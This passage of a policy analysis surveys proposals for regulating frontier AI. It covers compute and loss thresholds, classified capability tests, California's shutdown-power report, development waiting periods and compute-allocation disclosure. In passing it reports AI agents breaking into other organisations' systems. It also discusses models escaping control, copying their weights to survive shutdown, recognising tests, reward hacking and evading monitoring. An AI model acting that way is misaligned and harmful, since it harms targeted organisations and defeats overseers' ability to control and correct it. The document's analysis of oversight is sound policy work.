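Safety advocates had a different complaint, that Anthropic's draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic (over 50 people dead or badly hurt, or damage above $1 billion). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Department of Commerce could act, and it would have to persuade a federal court. The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

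Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that critics of Anthropic's draft preferred the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Under the draft, evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected them to compete by offering the easiest checks at the lowest price. Anthropic called its wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

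The FRONTIER Act also relies on company size. Zvi notes in *AI #179 Part 2* that its full licensing scheme applies only to companies with very large revenue and AI spending. So even some people who disliked Anthropic's bill support a size test.

### Testing what the model can do

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 avoids having to choose a compute threshold. It created a voluntary system for evaluating frontier models and giving the government early access to them, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. The Congressional Research Service describes the evaluations as classified benchmarks.

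A capability test with secret questions treats two equally capable models the same, even if one took ten times as much compute to train. Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to train on the questions, a practice that has made many public benchmarks less reliable. But it prevents outside researchers from checking whether the questions measure real dangers. Developers also can't calculate in advance whether a planned model will pass, whereas they can calculate its training compute.

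The government was already making such decisions in late June, when the White House told OpenAI to delay the public release of GPT-5.6 because of the same cybersecurity concerns that had blocked Claude Fable earlier that month. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during a preview, and that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. Hashim was glad that the government had acted, but pointed out that it had no defined standards or benchmarks for deciding when a model was safe to release. He described the result as a licensing regime, even though the order was voluntary.

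Test results depend heavily on the inference budget, so the government would have to choose a budget for each test and raise it as inference got cheaper. Pre-release tests would also miss models that a company uses only internally, such as the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using pretraining loss, which companies can measure earlier. Companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would not cross a limit until it had become better at understanding and monitoring its models. Loss is relevant to monitoring because a stronger pretrained model can do more of its reasoning internally, without writing it out where a person or another program could read it.

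Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on the day of McCandlish's announcement with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", but argued that it had serious drawbacks as a limit, mainly that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. The table gives his comparison for four OpenAI models, taken from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The last column uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

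| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

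Kaplan also feared that companies would respond to a limit on pretraining by relying more on reinforcement learning, in which a badly designed reward can teach a model to get high scores in unwanted ways. Larger pretrained models may behave better than smaller ones. In Anthropic's automated tests, the score for misaligned behaviour was 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautioned that this result is hard to interpret because models have become better at recognising tests.

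This is strong evidence against using loss as the only limit, but Pachocki had proposed combining it with other measurements. Kaplan's own list includes capability scores taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI is speeding up research. He would also have outside auditors work inside the companies and delay using a new model to build the next one.

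### Duties during development

California has the most detailed plan for regulating models before their release. On 18 September, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, Governor Newsom gave state agencies two months to recommend changes to the law, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 16 November. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that the report is not binding, and the legislature would have to pass its recommendations.

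Under SB 53, companies write their own safety frameworks. The report recommends that the state set minimum standards instead. Independent evaluators would check each company at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would license the evaluators and see their full findings.

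It might also choose which evaluator examines which company. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so they will be invited back. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes his remark and lists the main recommendations.

Companies would have to report any loss of control, even if it hurt nobody, and report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. This would fill the gap that California had found in the Hugging Face case, if the new law covered the company involved. The shorter deadline would not have changed much in July, since OpenAI announced its models' involvement a day after making the connection. But an OpenAI team had seen warning signs in late May. If the new rule had treated those as a loss of control, the state would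 have learned of them roughly six weeks before the attack.

The report also recommends letting officials shut a model down immediately if there is compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people will lose control of the model. A company could challenge the order in court, but the order would stay in effect unless a judge suspended it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger. Companies would need to prepare for shutdowns and test how a shutdown might fail, for example because a model had copied its parameters elsewhere. A shutdown order would not affect copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

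Duties like these still need a rule for which companies they bind. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, names this as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. The report is more cautious than the state's. Singer and colleagues see SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence for later laws. They warn that acting too soon could lock in rules that don't work, and that waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. They still expect California to need stronger evaluation, better information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that fully automates its own development. Tino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the report, has since become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.

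California may not act quickly. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and strongly supports the plan, expects companies to have several possible grounds for a lawsuit. They could argue that the rules violate free speech, that California is regulating beyond its borders, or that the shutdown power denies them a fair hearing. He also explains that a law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. It could take effect immediately if two-thirds of both houses agreed, or about three months after a special session, which needs only a simple majority.

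### A waiting period before new models do research

On 30 November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a federal law with some of the same duties. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that companies would have to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". The government could block models that testing showed to be unsafe.

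He also suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, so that people would have time to examine the model before thousands of copies began that work. Anthropic already waits 14 days, according to InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude* (2026). It had also delayed pretraining its next flagship model by six weeks, moved more than 100 specialists to security and safety work, and fixed over 18,000 weaknesses in its infrastructure.

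The effect of a waiting period depends on how often new models appear. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days apart. If a company finished training a new model every 75 days, a 14-day wait would keep its research agents on an older model about a fifth of the time. A 60-day wait would keep them on an older model about four-fifths of the time, and a 90-day wait would always keep them at least one model behind. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) had suggested a wait of about nine months, which would put the agents three or four models behind.

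Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit that works on AI safety, called Amodei's waiting periods "too fast" and said that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. His objection has some support, since even with a 90-day wait, the agents doing research would keep improving at the same rate, only a few months later. But each cycle would take longer, because a new model could not start work on its successor immediately. That delay would matter more if AI came to do nearly all the research, because people would then be doing little of the work that could continue during the wait.

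Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubted that regulators could safely approve models one at a time, because nobody knows how to reliably judge what dangers a model may pose later. They feared that companies would continue to take serious risks with official approval. Their objection applies to any system that relies on capability tests, but less to the waiting period itself, which would delay every covered model without requiring proof that it was dangerous.

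Bullock agreed with many of Amodei's proposals but questioned whether Anthropic would support them in Congress. The only federal bill its lobbyists had promoted was the October draft, which would have made dangerous models hard to block. Amodei has promised to make the new proposals one of his top priorities, so the company's position on the next strong bill will be better evidence of its support than his essay. Amodei rejects a complete pause because he considers it infeasible and thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed such a pause until comprehensive federal rules are in place, along with a permanent ban on AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities.

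### Rules on how companies use their compute

To enforce a waiting period, an auditor would have to know which models were doing a company's research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), published on 17 November, proposes that AI companies record what all their chips are doing and regularly publish the totals.

A company would first log every job, with the chip-hours it used, the type of chip, and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, the log would point to the code and datasets, any agent that started the job, and any further jobs it launched. For inference, the log would record the model, the number of tokens, and whether the output would later be used for training. The company would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-hours.

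Next, software and human reviewers would sort the jobs by whether they advance the company's AI capabilities. Capabilities work would include running experiments on algorithms, preparing data, training stronger models, and running internal inference that supports any of these. Work that improves both capabilities and safety would count as capabilities work. The company would publish the result, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify it.

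In Dean and Larsen's example of a company under no limits, capabilities research takes 64% of compute. Another 2% serves customers but produces text that the company later trains on, which brings the total for capabilities to 66%. Serving other customers takes 19%, monitoring for misuse 4%, other research 4%, and idle chips 7%. With pacing, capabilities work falls to 20% and serving customers rises to 51%.

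For a company with 100,000 chips, the change would reduce the number available for capabilities work from 66,000 to 20,000. If all of those chips trained one model at the worked example's speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 145 days instead of 44. The company would also need the chips for experiments to improve the model, so it would have to run fewer experiments, train a smaller model, or finish the model later.

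The 66% figure is realistic. Tom's Hardware estimated that at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, though some of that would not count as capabilities work.

A fixed share still allows the amount of research to grow. Anthropic's compute bill rose 3.8-fold in the year to the first half of 2026. At that rate, a company that cut the share for capabilities work from 66% to 20% would return to its earlier spending on that work in about eleven months. A regulator that wanted a lasting slowdown would have to keep lowering the share or limit the total amount.

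Companies might accept this more readily than a pause, because they could sell the compute they were no longer using for research. In Dean and Larsen's example, the share of compute serving customers would rise about 2.7-fold. The scheme would slow the arrival of new dangerous abilities but would not reduce the harm that existing ones can do, because cheaper and more plentiful inference would also benefit people who misuse models.

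Lifland and colleagues, including Dean and Larsen, had proposed a stricter division in August. At least 70% of compute would serve customers and at least 25% would go to safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25%, to discourage them from passing off capabilities work as safety research.

California's report includes a version of these ideas. Companies would have to tell the state every quarter how they divide their compute, including the share used by AI systems doing AI research, and the state could cap that share if the risk became unacceptable. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has endorsed other parts of the report, such as the shutdown power, but according to Wiblin he did not mention the cap.

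The hardest part of capping capabilities work is defining it. Dean and Larsen admit that they can't give a precise definition. A team that builds a better monitor for agents, for example, may learn how to build better agents. Wiblin warns that companies could relabel research to avoid a cap.

As a partial check, companies would publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that they had classified as not advancing capabilities. They would pick the projects at random, weighted by compute. If mislabelled projects used 10% of the compute in that category, the sample would have a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) of including at least one. If they used only 2%, the chance would be 45%. A reader would still have to recognise the mislabelled project from the company's description. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosures in the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, and later move them into financial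 reports or another document with real penalties for false statements.

### Rules for each use of a model

A company's total inference for customers is a poor guide to what those customers do. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a September study from the University of Chester, examines rules that would apply when people use a model. It starts from the objection, which Ord had also made, that training thresholds leave out inference.

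Ansari gives an example much like Ord's, in which a model reasons at length or makes many attempts and so matches one trained with a hundred times as much compute. A well-funded user might be able to afford that for an important task, and the inference compute would appear in the provider's records but not in any count of training compute.

The study rates twenty ways to govern inference, divided into monitoring, verification and enforcement. The scale runs from tools providers could use now to ideas no one has yet built. For fifteen of the twenty, at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. The ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second person independently rated seven of the twenty, agreed on five, and was one step more cautious on the other two.

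One approach would have cloud companies verify their customers' identities, keep records, and refuse service to those who broke the rules, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. Researchers first proposed this for training, where a few large customers rent many chips for months. Inference is harder to supervise because customers send huge numbers of small requests, often through software, and checking them can mean reading people's private conversations.

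A high rating means only that the technology exists. In Ansari's analysis, the ready tools work when the company running the model cooperates and the user has limited or moderate skill, but none is adequate against a government that runs the model on its own hardware. Fine-tuning can remove a model's built-in safeguards. Controls on the platform that hosts the model may still work, but an open-weight model on a private computer may have no such platform.

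Ansari would keep training compute as a first filter and then add rules on inference. Those rules would work best where one company runs a model and another uses it. During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI was the model's developer, provider and user, so a rule requiring providers to monitor their customers would have left OpenAI monitoring itself.
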